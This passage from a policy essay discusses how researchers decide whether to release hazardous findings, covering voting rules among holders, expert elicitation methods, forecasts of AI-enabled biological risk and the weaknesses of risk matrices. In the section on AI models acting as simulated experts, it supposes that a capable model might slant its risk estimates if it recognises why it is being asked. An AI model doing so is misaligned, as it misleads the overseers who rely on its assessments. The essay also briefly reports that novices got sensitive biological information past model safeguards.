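Existing institutions can settle some of these decisions. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to pause research that combined DNA from different organisms, and the pause lasted until they settled on guidelines at the Asilomar conference in February 1975. National laws can do the same within a country, but the problem remains between countries because the finding may come out wherever the rules are loosest.

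The main objection to this deference is historical. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most people with access to them presumably thought he should not. Bostrom and colleagues concede that it is not at all clear whether following their advice would have made the past better. They reply that people may remember the successful rebels best, and that past societies were often too hostile to independent action for other reasons. The critical essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* builds its case on their concession.

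The Ellsberg case does not fit the model well, because the model assumes that holders share a goal and make random mistakes, whereas officials had an interest in hiding their own failures. A lone publisher can correct a group that is biased towards secrecy. So before deferring to the other holders of an AI finding, a researcher should ask whether its release could hurt them, for example through lost sales or a lawsuit.

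### When any one holder can block a release

Sometimes a finding can be published only if everyone involved agrees. For example, five companies might investigate a flaw together under a contract that forbids any of them to publish without the others' consent. If publishing would be right but each company has a 10% chance of wrongly objecting, the chance that at least one blocks it is again 41%. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same problem in reverse and compare it to the vetoes of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council.

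Holders can choose a rule between these extremes. The table assumes five holders, each of whom independently makes a mistake with probability 10%.

| Votes needed to publish | Chance of publishing when they should withhold | Chance of withholding when they should publish |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 0.001% |
| 2 | 8.1% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 4 | 0.05% | 8.1% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

If harmful and useful findings are equally common, requiring four votes for release is better than requiring three only when mistakenly releasing a finding does more than nine times as much damage as mistakenly withholding one. The ratio could easily be that high for a method of making a pandemic virus, but it might not be for a flaw in a hospital's software, because withholding that finding also leaves patients at risk.

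Earlier findings suggest that requiring unanimity is generally a poor way to combine what committee members know. *A rationale for unanimity in committees* accepts this but identifies an exception when members have a personal stake in how they vote, for example because they expect blame. A majority rule then lets each member leave the responsible choice to the others. Under unanimity they share the responsibility equally, which can encourage them to report honestly what they know.

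The holders can limit the damage from a veto by agreeing on a disclosure deadline before they investigate. If their contract requires them to disclose the flaw after 90 days unless three of the five companies vote to extend the period, no single company can keep it secret indefinitely.

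## Can structured expert elicitation supply the probabilities?

Release calculations depend on probabilities that nobody can estimate from past cases. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* cites a count of 42 bioterrorism incidents between 1972 and 2014, of which only the 2001 anthrax letters killed anyone. An analyst can use this count to estimate how often people attempt such attacks, but not how likely an attack is to kill 100,000 people. The analyst has to ask experts for that probability, and structured expert elicitation is a way to ask them that guards against some of their usual mistakes.

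Structured expert elicitation has a fairly good record on questions whose answers researchers can check later. But experts' estimates of the probability of catastrophic misuse differ by a factor of a hundred or more, and there are too few events to show who is right.

### Delphi and IDEA

Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. A facilitator sends every member of a panel the same questions, and they answer separately, usually with reasons. The facilitator then sends everyone a summary of the answers without names, and they can revise their own. This continues for a fixed number of rounds or until people stop changing their answers. The result is usually the median answer and some measure of the spread.

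Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a famous colleague. Gene Rowe and George Wright, who reviewed the experiments in 1999, found that Delphi groups did better than simple pooling of separate answers in 12 studies, worse in two and about the same in two. But panellists may move towards the middle just because it is the middle, so a narrower spread in the last round does not show that the answer has improved.

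The result also depends on who is on the panel. *Improving governance in the age of synthetic biology*, a Delphi study of biosecurity and new technologies, sought 8 to 20 people in German-speaking countries, partly by asking experts to recommend others. It did not seek out specialists in the new technologies. Such a panel knows how biosecurity works but has less basis for judging what AI will soon be able to do.

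The IDEA protocol, which Australian researchers developed, keeps the private answers but lets people talk in between. Its name stands for its four steps:

1. Investigate: each expert researches the question, then privately gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best estimate, and a percentage for how sure they are that the truth lies between the extremes.
2. Discuss: the experts see everyone's anonymous answers, compare their evidence and clear up different readings of the question.
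3. Estimate: each expert privately gives a second answer.
4. Aggregate: the facilitator combines the second answers, usually as a plain average.

Experts must consider the extremes before they give a best estimate, which helps reduce overconfidence. They do not have to agree at the end.

Hemming and colleagues tested IDEA in 2018 on 14 future events and conditions on the Great Barrier Reef. They randomly assigned 76 participants to eight groups and later scored the answers against what happened. A group's pooled answer was almost always better than its members' own answers, and both improved in the second round. Because the same people answered twice, some of the improvement may have come from reconsidering the question rather than from the discussion.

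### Cooke's classical model

Delphi and IDEA usually give every expert's judgment equal weight. The mathematician Roger Cooke's classical model instead gives more weight to experts who do well on a test.

The test consists of calibration questions, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn but the experts do not. Hoffmann, Devleesschauwer and colleagues (2017), in *Attribution of global foodborne disease to specific foods*, used the model for the World Health Organization (WHO) and put the usual number of questions at 8 to 15. The questions have to come from the same subject as the real ones, because a person may judge one subject well and another badly. Since the experts aren't expected to know the exact answers, they give three values for each question: a low value that they think the true answer has a 5% chance of falling below, a middle value, and a high value that they think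 it has a 5% chance of exceeding.

Bui, Groothuis-Oudshoorn and colleagues (2024), in *Palliative Non-Operative Management in Geriatric Hip Fracture Patients*, show how this works on a small scale. They studied how Dutch surgeons and surgical trainees judged a frail patient's risk of dying within 30 days of a hip operation. Nine people answered 14 calibration questions about death rates in groups of real patients, such as those aged 90 or older who walked unaided and did not have dementia.

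The three values divide the possible answers into four intervals. If an expert is perfectly calibrated, 5% of the true answers should fall below the lowest value, 45% in each of the two middle intervals, and 5% above the highest. The model measures the mismatch between these shares and what happened:

Mismatch = 2*N* × Σ *s*ᵢ ln(*s*ᵢ/*p*ᵢ)

*N* is the number of questions, *s*ᵢ is the share of true answers that fall in interval *i*, and *p*ᵢ is the share expected from a perfectly calibrated expert. The statistical accuracy score is the chance that such an expert would have a mismatch at least this large. The analyst looks up this chance in a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The table gives the scores of four hypothetical experts who answer 14 questions.

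| True answers below the range | In the lower half | In the upper half | Above the range | Accuracy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 1 | 0.97 |
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 0.017 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 0.0003 |

The score falls very quickly as an expert's ranges miss more answers. An expert who misses four of the 14 still does reasonably well, but one who misses eight scores almost nothing.

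An expert could be accurate by giving ranges too wide to be useful, so the model also scores information. It compares the expert's answer with one that spreads the probability evenly over every plausible value:

Information = Σ *p*ᵢ ln(*p*ᵢ/*r*ᵢ)

Here *r*ᵢ is the fraction of the plausible range that interval *i* covers. Suppose a death rate could plausibly be anything from 0 to 50%. An expert who gives 5%, 10% and 20% has an information score of 0.88, and one who gives 2%, 15% and 40% has a score of 0.14.

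An expert's weight is proportional to accuracy multiplied by information. If those two answers are typical, and the first expert has an accuracy score of 0.29 and the second 0.97, the products are 0.25 and 0.14, so the first expert gets 65% of the weight and the second 35%. A third expert with ranges as narrow as the first expert's but an accuracy score of 0.0003 would get less than 0.1%. The analyst can also give no weight to experts whose accuracy falls below a threshold, and set that threshold where the combined answer scores best.

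In the hip-fracture study, only two of the nine participants scored above 0.05. Both were trainees, with scores of 0.53 and 0.32, and together they received 93% of the weight. The senior surgeons in the wider study had a median of 11 years' experience, compared with four for the trainees, so seniority would have been a poor way to choose whom to trust.

However, the pooled estimate was almost entirely the opinion of two people, selected by their answers to 14 questions. Most findings would warrant a larger panel. Bui and colleagues also had to fill in missing records for a fifth of the patients before calculating the true answers.

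### Does weighting the experts help?

Most of the early evidence on performance weights came from testing the weighted answers on the same questions used to set the weights. On this test, Aspinall, Cooke and colleagues (2016) report in *Evaluation of a Performance-Based Expert Elicitation*, performance weights scored better than equal weights in 97% of 33 panels. The test favors performance weights, because an expert who was lucky on those questions gets more weight and then improves the weighted score on the same questions.

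In 2008 the decision analyst Robert Clemen tried a harder test. He removed one calibration question at a time, recalculated the weights from the others, and predicted the missing answer. Performance weights did better in only nine of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Cooke replied that this procedure is biased against his model. When the analyst removes a question that an expert got badly wrong, that expert looks better on the remaining questions and so gets more weight in predicting the answer they got wrong.

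In a 2014 cross-validation of 62 studies, Eggstaff and colleagues split each study's calibration questions into two sets in every possible way, calculated the weights from one set and tested them on the other, which avoided relying on single questions. A study with ten questions allows 1,022 such splits. According to Bamber, Aspinall and Cooke (2016), in *A commentary on “how to interpret expert judgment assessments”*, performance weights did better when the splits were aggregated.

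In 2017, Abigail Colson and Cooke updated the comparison with 33 newer studies, calculating the weights from 80% of the questions each time. Performance weights had the better combined score in 26 studies, which would happen by chance about once in a thousand times. They scored better because they gave narrower ranges. Their answers contained about twice as much information as those from equal weighting, but their accuracy score was about a quarter lower.

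That may be a bad trade for someone deciding whether to release a dangerous method. If correct, a range of 1% to 2% for the probability of an attack is more useful than 1% to 9%, but an incorrect range could lead the holder to publish something deadly.

The model also does less well in difficult conditions. For the WHO study, 72 experts around the world worked remotely, in five languages, and none had done this kind of exercise before. Performance weights beat equal weights in only 69% of 112 panels, even on the more lenient test, and the panels shared many members, so they are not 112 separate tests. Only four of the 72 experts (6%) had an accuracy score above 0.05, compared with 29% of experts in other studies.

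Simple averages of the WHO experts' estimates were acceptably accurate, although nearly all the experts were badly calibrated individually. The averages were vague, with a mean information score of about 0.5, compared with 1.14 when the experts were weighted by performance. So a holder with little time can get much of the benefit by asking several people separately and averaging their answers. Choosing only the most confident people would be a mistake, because the experts with the narrowest ranges tended to be the least accurate.

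Bamber and colleagues warn against combining experts' judgments by averaging their percentiles, for example by taking the mean of their 95th percentiles. If one expert assigns a probability density of 0.99 to some outcome and another assigns 0.01, averaging the densities gives 0.5. Averaging percentiles amounts to taking the harmonic mean of the densities, which here is about 0.02. One doubtful expert can therefore almost remove an outcome that a colleague thinks likely, and in a release decision that outcome could be the catastrophe. In 18 of 33 panels, answers averaged this way failed the usual test of statistical accuracy.

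### When an average hides the disagreement

Granger Morgan, an engineer who has run many elicitations, made a different objection in 2014. When experts disagree because they have different theories of how something works, an average of their answers may describe a world none of them believes in. He recommends analyzing the decision separately with each expert's answers to see whether the disagreement would change the choice. He also warns against using elicitation as an easy substitute for research.

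Supporters of Cooke's model have a partial reply. Bamber and colleagues treat non-overlapping ranges as a possible sign that the question is ambiguous or that the experts know different things, and would normally go back to the experts before combining their answers. The WHO also wanted an estimate it could check against calibration questions, which is harder to produce without combining the experts' answers.

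Both approaches are easy to try on Douglas's flu example, in which publishing is worth 2,500 − 100,000*p* lives and *p* is the probability of an attack. The hypothetical private report is worth 2,000 lives minus the deaths from one-fifth of that attack risk. Suppose five experts give these probabilities:

| Probability of an attack if published | Value of publishing in lives | Value of a private report in lives |
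|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2,000 | 1,900 |
| 1% | 1,500 | 1,800 |
| 1% | 1,500 | 1,800 |
| 2% | 500 | 1,600 |
| 9% | −6,500 | 200 |

If the holder can only publish or withhold, the decision depends on how the experts' estimates are combined. The median, 1%, is below the break-even point of 2.5% and favours publishing, while the mean, 2.7%, is just above it and favours withholding. The mean is the right choice for an expected-value calculation if each expert is equally likely to be right, because the median ignores how far the last expert is from the others.

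The experts' disagreement hardly matters when the private report is a third option. Reporting privately is the best option by four of the five experts' figures, and by the fifth expert's figures it saves only 100 fewer lives than publishing.

### Why attacks are harder to judge than hip operations

Bui and colleagues had data from 7,506 patients to use in writing their calibration questions. No comparable data exist for catastrophic attacks, and waiting for more will not help much. Suppose one expert thinks the annual risk of a catastrophe is 0.3% and another thinks it is 1.5%. A year without a catastrophe is slightly more likely if the first expert is right, but it would take about 190 such years for the evidence to favour that expert by ten to one.

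A 2005 survey shows how hard it is to check experts' probabilities against what happened. The American senator Richard Lugar asked security experts how likely a nuclear attack was within ten years, and Johns Hopkins APL (2024), a US research laboratory, quotes a news report that put the result at 29%. No attack came, but that is only weak evidence that the estimate was too high, because an event with a 29% chance usually does not happen. Ten years without an attack would be only 1.4 times as likely if the true chance were 1% as if it were 29%.

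In *Assessing the Bioweapons Threat*, Boddie, Watson and colleagues (2015) used Delphi on a question close to a release decision. The US government had stopped funding some influenza research until it had a risk-benefit analysis. Boddie and colleagues pointed out that this analysis first needed estimates of how likely bioweapons were to threaten national security and of the risk that legitimate research would be misused. They called such an assessment "fraught with uncertainty".

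Attackers also adapt. If defenders make one method harder, an attacker may switch to another, and publishing a finding may change what both sides do. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* noted that most current models of AI risk are snapshots that leave out this adaptation. An expert who was well calibrated about last year's attackers may be wrong about next year's, so an elicited probability should have an expiry date.

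Good calibration questions are easier to find for software flaws than for biological misuse. A panel judging a software flaw could predict how many of the flaws reported this month vendors will fix within 90 days, or how many of them attackers will exploit, and the analyst could score the predictions by the next quarter. For biological misuse, the analyst can ask how many minor incidents will occur or how laboratory experiments will turn out, but doing well on either is weak evidence that someone can estimate the chance of an engineered epidemic.

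Discussion can be hazardous, because experts who explain why they expect an attack may have to describe one. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that, for this reason, the organisers of a 2022 forecasting tournament with 169 participants asked about catastrophic pathogens in separate surveys rather than in the main event. This was prudent, but it removed the exchange of arguments that Delphi and IDEA rely on to improve judgements.

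### Forecasts of AI-enabled biological risk

*Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in July 2025, was then the largest study of what experts think about AI and bioweapons. The institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 "superforecasters", generalists with a strong record in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. They estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028, and how that chance would change under various conditions.

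| Condition | Median expert's annual probability |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with AI safeguards and mandatory screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

The superforecasters gave similar answers. Most participants did not expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030, but the institute and the nonprofit SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. The experts' forecasts were at least five years too late, even though the question was close to their own work. AI had probably reached another of the listed capabilities too.

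The 0.4% estimate for safeguards depends on the safeguards working. Scale AI reports that nearly 90% of participants in the 2026 study of novices had no meaningful difficulty getting sensitive biological information from models despite the safeguards. If that is typical, the estimate applies to protections that the models in that study did not have.

A second survey found the opposite error. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) compared forecasts by 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists with the results of a randomised trial by the nonprofit Active Site. In the trial, 153 novices spent eight weeks on laboratory tasks relevant to reconstructing a virus, some with only the internet and some with language models as well.

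| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast of success on all three core tasks | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

These percentages represent about five people in one group and four in the other. With so few successes, the true rate for people using language models could plausibly be from about 1% to 13%, but this range still excludes the median forecast. The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, although the differences between the groups of forecasters were not statistically significant.

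The two surveys do not support a simple correction to expert forecasts. Experts expected AI to pass a written test later than it did, but they overestimated how much it would help beginners with laboratory work. Adjusting all their forecasts upward because they had been too complacent about the test would have made the second error worse.

The forecasters also estimated the chance of an accidental or deliberate human-caused outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. The median was again 0.3%, but a quarter of the forecasters said 0.005% or less and a quarter said 1% or more, a 200-fold difference between the quartiles.

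Parry and colleagues then did something like Cooke's weighting by selecting the 15 forecasters who had been most accurate on 12 questions with known answers. Their median forecast was 0.18%, and the middle half ranged from 0.01% to 0.725%, still about a 70-fold difference. Selecting for accuracy about the trial did little to reduce disagreement on the question that matters for policy.

Evidence and feedback had a larger effect. Of the 77 forecasters, 65 answered again after seeing the trial results and each other's forecasts. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell to 0.2% and the spread narrowed considerably. Because the forecasters saw the results and the other forecasts together, some of that change may be conformity to the group, as in any Delphi study.

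The surveys also make it hard to trust conditional estimates, which give the risk if AI gains a certain ability. In the first survey, experts said the risk would rise from 0.3% to 1.5% once AI matched the virologists. AI had matched them by the time of the second survey, but the median estimate was still 0.3%. The panels and the definitions of the outbreak differed, and some respondents may not have known about the test result. Still, a holder who relied on the conditional estimate would have used a risk five times as high as the one a similar panel gave once the condition was met.

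### Levels, ratios and marginal harm

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) models the risk using separate estimates of how many people could make a dangerous virus, how many would try, how many would evade the authorities, how often an attack would start an epidemic and how many people would die. Separating the estimates makes it easier to see which ones experts disagree about.

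Righetti considered AI that let another 10% of science graduates make viruses as complex as influenza and also helped them plan. He estimated that the annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, with a 90% range of 0.15% to 13% for the higher figure. Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the work, and their medians were 0.1% and 0.6%. Their answers were not independent of his because they had his report. He also cites analysts who used similar models of nuclear terrorism and reached vastly different conclusions.

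Experts seem to agree more about the relative increase in risk than about its absolute size. The risk would rise about sevenfold by Righetti's figures, sixfold by his reviewers', and fivefold by the first survey's, though for somewhat different capabilities. Workshop participants thought such agreement could be enough to rank safeguards, even when the absolute numbers differ.

An estimate of relative risk is not enough for a release decision, because marginal harm also depends on the baseline probability. If a capability makes an epidemic five times as likely, the annual probability rises by 0.02 percentage points for a panelist whose baseline is 0.005%, and by 4 points for one whose baseline is 1%. At 100,000 deaths per epidemic, those increases amount to 20 and 4,000 expected deaths a year. A single finding would normally add less risk than a whole new capability, and none of these panels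 estimated how much less.

### Asking AI models instead

Experts who understand both biology and AI are scarce, and panels take months to organise. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) therefore pairs a human Delphi study with a simulated one in which language models play the experts. The human study uses IDEA's four-part questions.

*Scalable Delphi* (2026) compares simulated expert panels with two human ones. Five copies of a model, each with a different expert persona, estimated the chance that an attacker using AI of a given ability would succeed in developing malware. They started from a 25% chance without AI and answered in two rounds. The models' probability estimates were close to the human medians. A panel of Claude Opus 4.1 gave systematically higher risks than the human experts, typically 12.8 percentage points away from one human panel, but ranked the tasks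 in the same order. Models and people differed more on how many attackers there would be and how often each would try.

This is evidence that models can imitate a panel, which is useful if the panel is right. But the human panels had no true answers to check their estimates against either.

Forecasts of ordinary events provide a better test, and AI models now do well at them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)*, a dashboard from September 2026, uses several leading models to forecast catastrophic risks every week. The institute says the best models approach superforecasters' accuracy on its benchmark, and it presents the dashboard as a supplement to human judgment. Weekly updates suit a field in which a forecast for 2030 can come true within months. But the benchmark scores only questions that get answers, so it shares the weakness of other calibration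 tests for catastrophes.

Workshop participants also worried about circularity, because a model that estimates how dangerous AI is may share the blind spots of the system it is judging. A more capable model might slant its answers if it recognises why it is being asked. Copies of the same model would also make many of the same mistakes, as the three models that judged prediction markets did.

### Finding out instead of asking

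The workshop report attributes much of the demand for elicitation to weak tests of AI systems. Nobody has measured how benchmark scores translate into harm, so analysts ask experts to guess. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, would rather measure how much AI improves what people can do, by comparing people working alone, AI alone, and both together. For dangerous tasks, researchers have to use harmless stand-ins and show that success at them predicts success at the real ones.

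Vaccaro and colleagues also argue that such experiments should be large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting a worrying effect, since missing one is worse than a false alarm. When a result is not statistically significant, researchers should test whether the effect is small enough to ignore, rather than just report no difference. Active Site's trial had about nine successes in total, so it was stronger evidence against high forecasts than evidence that AI did not help.

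An experiment cannot measure whether anyone will want to attack, so some inputs will remain judgments. The holder can find out which of them need an expert panel by varying each one across its plausible range and recalculating. If varying an input never changes which option is best, a rough guess is enough. Workshop participants suggested this kind of sensitivity test as a partial check for models that have no outcomes to test against.

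## Do review forms and risk matrices make judgments more consistent?

An institution that reviews many findings needs different reviewers to treat similar findings alike. Otherwise, whether a researcher can publish depends on who reads the draft. Review forms are meant to make judgments more consistent by having every reviewer answer the same questions in the same order. Many end in a risk matrix, a grid that assigns a risk category to each combination of likelihood and severity ratings.

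There is little evidence that review forms and risk matrices make judgments more consistent. In the most relevant study, experts who had all completed the same form still disagreed about how risky a project was and what to do about it. A matrix can also rank two risks in the wrong order even when everyone fills it in correctly.

### How the RAND framework works

Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues (2025), in *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity*, set out a complete procedure for RAND's Meselson Center, which studies biological threats. The center needed a way to decide whether to publish hazardous results from its own research, including work on AI in biology that falls outside US dual-use policy. The procedure has three stages:

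1. Before submitting a proposal, the project leader completes a ten-question form, usually in under 30 minutes. The first question is whether the project is likely to reveal a new type of information hazard, create a new example of a known type, or make an existing hazard worse. A leader who answers "no" can skip the follow-up questions. Anyone else describes the information, who could misuse it, how severe the harm could be and how the team would reduce the risk. The form also covers the benefits that would be lost if the team dropped the work or restricted the results.
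2. Within eight weeks of the start, and no later than the midpoint, the team spends about an hour on a second form with 16 questions. The team rates how likely various risks are, and says whether anyone could prevent misuse, detect it early or trace it to the culprit.
3. At the end of the project, before publication, the team completes both forms again. The center's leaders compare the new answers with the old ones.

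The third stage provides the second check before publication that a case like the mousepox experiment calls for.

When a hazard is new, severe or hard to judge, the leaders can convene an independent review entity, a panel of experts from inside and outside the organisation. The leaders decide when to convene it and whether to follow its advice, so it is less independent than government reviewers would be under the separation of powers that Evans and colleagues wanted.

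Likelihood scores run from 1 ("almost no chance") to 5 ("almost certainly"), with probability ranges adapted from a standard for US intelligence analysts. Consequence scores run from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). The team averages the answers on each scale, converts the averages to "anchored scores", and finds the matching cell in a five-by-five matrix. Each cell belongs to one of four risk groups.

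| Risk group | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| Low | Proceed without restrictions |
| Intermediate | Proceed, but leave hazardous parts such as methods or sensitive data out of the publication |
| High | Proceed, but share the results only with selected people who need to know |
| Critical | Do not conduct the research |

For example, a study that scores 3 for likelihood and 2 for consequence is an intermediate risk, so the team would publish its results without the methods or the sensitive data.

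These recommendations are a starting point, and the leaders can choose others, as they may often need to. Redacting the methods, for instance, does little to reduce an idea hazard. The recommendation for critical risks comes too late for a team that already has the result. One expert whom Atanda and colleagues consulted also warned that information is very hard to control once the government has it, even on a need-to-know basis.

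The matrix also leaves out benefits. It puts a finding that would greatly help defenders in the same category as an equally risky one that would help nobody. The leaders are supposed to weigh the benefits separately, using the team's written answers, but they have no scale for doing so. Two leaders could therefore agree on every score and still make different decisions.

Atanda and colleagues tested the questions on invented scenarios in a tabletop exercise and on existing RAND projects in dry runs, which helped them refine the wording. They do not report whether two people who separately completed the forms for the same project gave it the same scores, which would be easy to check.

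### A template for justifying secrecy

In July 2026, Navaie proposed a procedure for AI alignment research that puts the burden of proof on secrecy. Researchers normally publish, and a committee has to complete a form before they can withhold anything. The committee includes the lead researcher, a safety reviewer with no connection to the study and at least one outside expert in the subject. Its members sign a template with five parts:

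1. Who could misuse the material, how, and on what scale.
2. How plausible the misuse is and how much harm to expect.
3. Whether redaction, controlled access or another measure could reduce the risk.
4. Which level of disclosure applies.
5. A date or condition for reconsidering the restriction.

Any missing part is a reason to refuse the restriction. The levels of disclosure are full publication, publication with redactions, access for vetted outsiders, and delayed release. None is permanent secrecy. Researchers who delay a release still announce that the material exists and explain why they are holding it back.

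A public log lists the categories of material withheld, the date for reconsideration and the committee members. Anyone can then object that the restriction is too broad, that the committee was not independent enough, or that the reconsideration date has passed. An objection leads to a second review by a new committee, at least half of whose members took no part in the first decision.

The second review is a useful feature that the RAND framework lacks. It adds another verdict on the same case, so over time the log could be used to measure how often committees agree. This measure would be imperfect because people object mainly to doubtful decisions, and up to half of the second committee's members may be defending their own earlier verdict.

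Navaie argues that logging a decision opens it to scrutiny without undermining the restriction. This is reasonable for an ordinary software flaw, but less so for a result as surprising as Google's quantum attack.

Navaie reports no trial of the committee or its template. His kappa of 0.79 measures agreement on the separate scoring rubric, and it is based on only three papers that a second person also scored, with 24 ratings in all.

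### How a matrix can rank risks wrongly

The best-known criticism of risk matrices is *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* by the risk analyst Cox (2008). He noted that many organisations had adopted them, partly because national and international standards encouraged it, but that little research had tested whether they improve decisions.

A simple example, not Cox's own, shows the basic problem. Suppose a matrix divides likelihood and severity, each measured from 0 to 1, into five equal bands numbered 1 to 5. The reviewer multiplies the two band numbers to get a score.

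| | Likelihood | Severity | True risk (likelihood × severity) | Bands | Matrix score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding A | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.17 | 3 and 3 | 9 |
| Finding B | 0.39 | 0.59 | 0.23 | 2 and 3 | 6 |

Finding B is about 37% riskier than finding A but scores one-third lower, even though no reviewer has made a mistake. B's likelihood falls just short of band 3, and its score doesn't reflect that its severity is near the top of its band. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) retells an example of Cox's in which a matrix from a US military standard ranks two environmental hazards in the wrong order.

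Cox also shows that a typical matrix may correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. Many of the other pairs get the same rating even when one risk is much larger.

The errors are worst when the most likely harms are the least severe. For example, a two-by-two matrix might divide each scale at 0.5 and rate a risk as low if both values are below 0.5 and as medium if only one is. If likelihood and severity add up to 0.75 for every hazard, every risk rated medium is smaller than every risk rated low, so a manager who follows the matrix will do worse than one who chooses at random. A hazard with a likelihood of 0.65 and a severity of 0.10 is rated medium, although its true risk (likelihood times severity) is only 0.065. A hazard with 0.375 on both scales is rated low, although its true risk is 0.14.

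Misuse of AI findings may well follow this pattern, since petty fraud is much more common than mass murder. But real hazards follow it less exactly than the example does. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, tested Cox's argument on Canadian data about 12 infections that blood transfusions can transmit. The more severe infections were much rarer, with a correlation of −0.81.

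The matrix ranked the real infections in broadly the right order. Vatanpour and colleagues produced the reversal that Cox predicted only by adding hypothetical infections that fitted the trend in the data. However, risks within the low-risk category alone differed by a factor of 1,000. The researchers conclude that a matrix should inform a decision rather than drive it. Their benchmark also depended partly on judgment, because they had to assign each disease a number for severity.

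Wide categories matter more for hazardous findings than occasional reversals do. Atanda and colleagues merge the two lowest ranges in the intelligence standard into one, which runs up to 20%. In the flu example, the scientist should publish if the chance of an attack is 1% and withhold if it is 9%, but both figures would get a likelihood score of 1, so the matrix would give her the same recommendation.

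Atanda and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and cite Cox. They advise users to take special care with unlikely but severe events, and perhaps to calculate the expected value directly. That is sensible, but the most dangerous AI findings are likely to fall in this part of the matrix, so the matrix would help reviewers least with their most important decisions.

### Reading and filling in a matrix

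Reviewers also have to interpret the categories, and Cox points out that different users may give the same risk opposite ratings. According to Vatanpour and colleagues, Britain's National Health Service requires a matrix to give consistent results when staff in different jobs use it. An international standard on risk assessment, however, lists "significant variation between raters" as a limitation of risk matrices.

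Some of the confusion comes from the labels, which make a step from 2 to 3 look the same size as a step from 4 to 5. On many matrices, each level is actually several times higher than the last. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two randomised experiments on invented flood risks, with a total of 2,699 members of the British public. In the first, people who saw a standard matrix were no better at comparing risks than people who read a short paragraph of text.

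In the second experiment, each level was five times higher than the one before, and all participants were told this. Those who saw the levels labelled 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625 answered an average of 10.4 out of 18 comparison questions correctly, against 7.6 for those who saw the labels 1 to 5. An institution could easily make this change. But the experiments tested whether people could read a matrix that someone else had filled in, not whether better labels would lead two reviewers to put the same finding in the same cell.

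Colours can mislead people too. JPT's *Risk management*, a review of oil-industry papers, found that most coloured their matrices inconsistently, so that some red cells were less risky than some yellow ones. Researchers at Cambridge's Winton Centre found that people prefer changes that move a risk from one colour to another, and that highly numerate people are the most prone to this. The boundary between RAND's intermediate and high groups could affect scoring in a similar way. It determines whether a team may publish at all, so a team just above it has a strong reason to revisit its scores.

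### Eighteen experts and four projects

The most direct evidence on how much reviewers disagree comes from Greene, Alexanian and Palmer (2025), in *Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects*. In 2021 they recruited 18 experienced reviewers and 49 students through iGEM, an international competition in which student teams engineer organisms. The participants assessed up to four past projects from the competition:

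- using insects to deliver a virus that protects crops from bacteria
- expanding the genetic code so that cells can make new kinds of protein
- making a fungus better at killing cockroaches
- engineering bacteria to produce psilocybin, a psychedelic drug.

For each project, the participants read a background packet of four to eight pages and answered questions about possible harms and benefits. Greene and colleagues had adapted these questions from the US government's guide for institutions that review dual-use research. The participants then rated the overall risk from 1 to 5 and said which of eight strategies they would recommend, from extra training to stopping the project. Each project had 8 to 11 expert reviewers.

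For two of the projects, the experts' ratings covered four of the five possible points. Their ratings varied as much as the students' did. The experts' estimates of how much of today's synthetic biology could be dual-use research of concern (DURC) ranged from 3% to 100%. DURC is the US term for work that others could readily misuse to do serious harm.

Enthusiasm for a project does not explain the disagreement, since the participants most excited about a project rated it about as risky as the others did. But participants who saw more risk did recommend more strategies.

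Two experts who reviewed the same project agreed on whether to recommend a strategy about 60% of the time, on average. The experts recommended an average of 2.43 of the eight strategies, or 30%. Two people who each recommended strategies at random at that rate would agree 0.30² + 0.70² = 58% of the time. The experts therefore agreed hardly more often than chance would predict, so kappa is close to zero.

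Agreement was higher, at 81%, on whether to modify or stop a project, because few experts wanted to do either. It was 53% on the six milder strategies. One of these, managing how the team communicates its results, is the closest of the eight strategies to a release decision.

The students rated the risk once after reading the packet and again after answering the reflection questions. Their average rating did not change for any of the four projects. This is the closest thing to a test of the form, and it suggests that answering the questions did not make students more or less worried overall. But an average can stay the same while individual ratings move closer together or further apart. The experts rated the risk only once, so the study cannot show whether they would have disagreed even more without the form.

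### From single reviewers to panels

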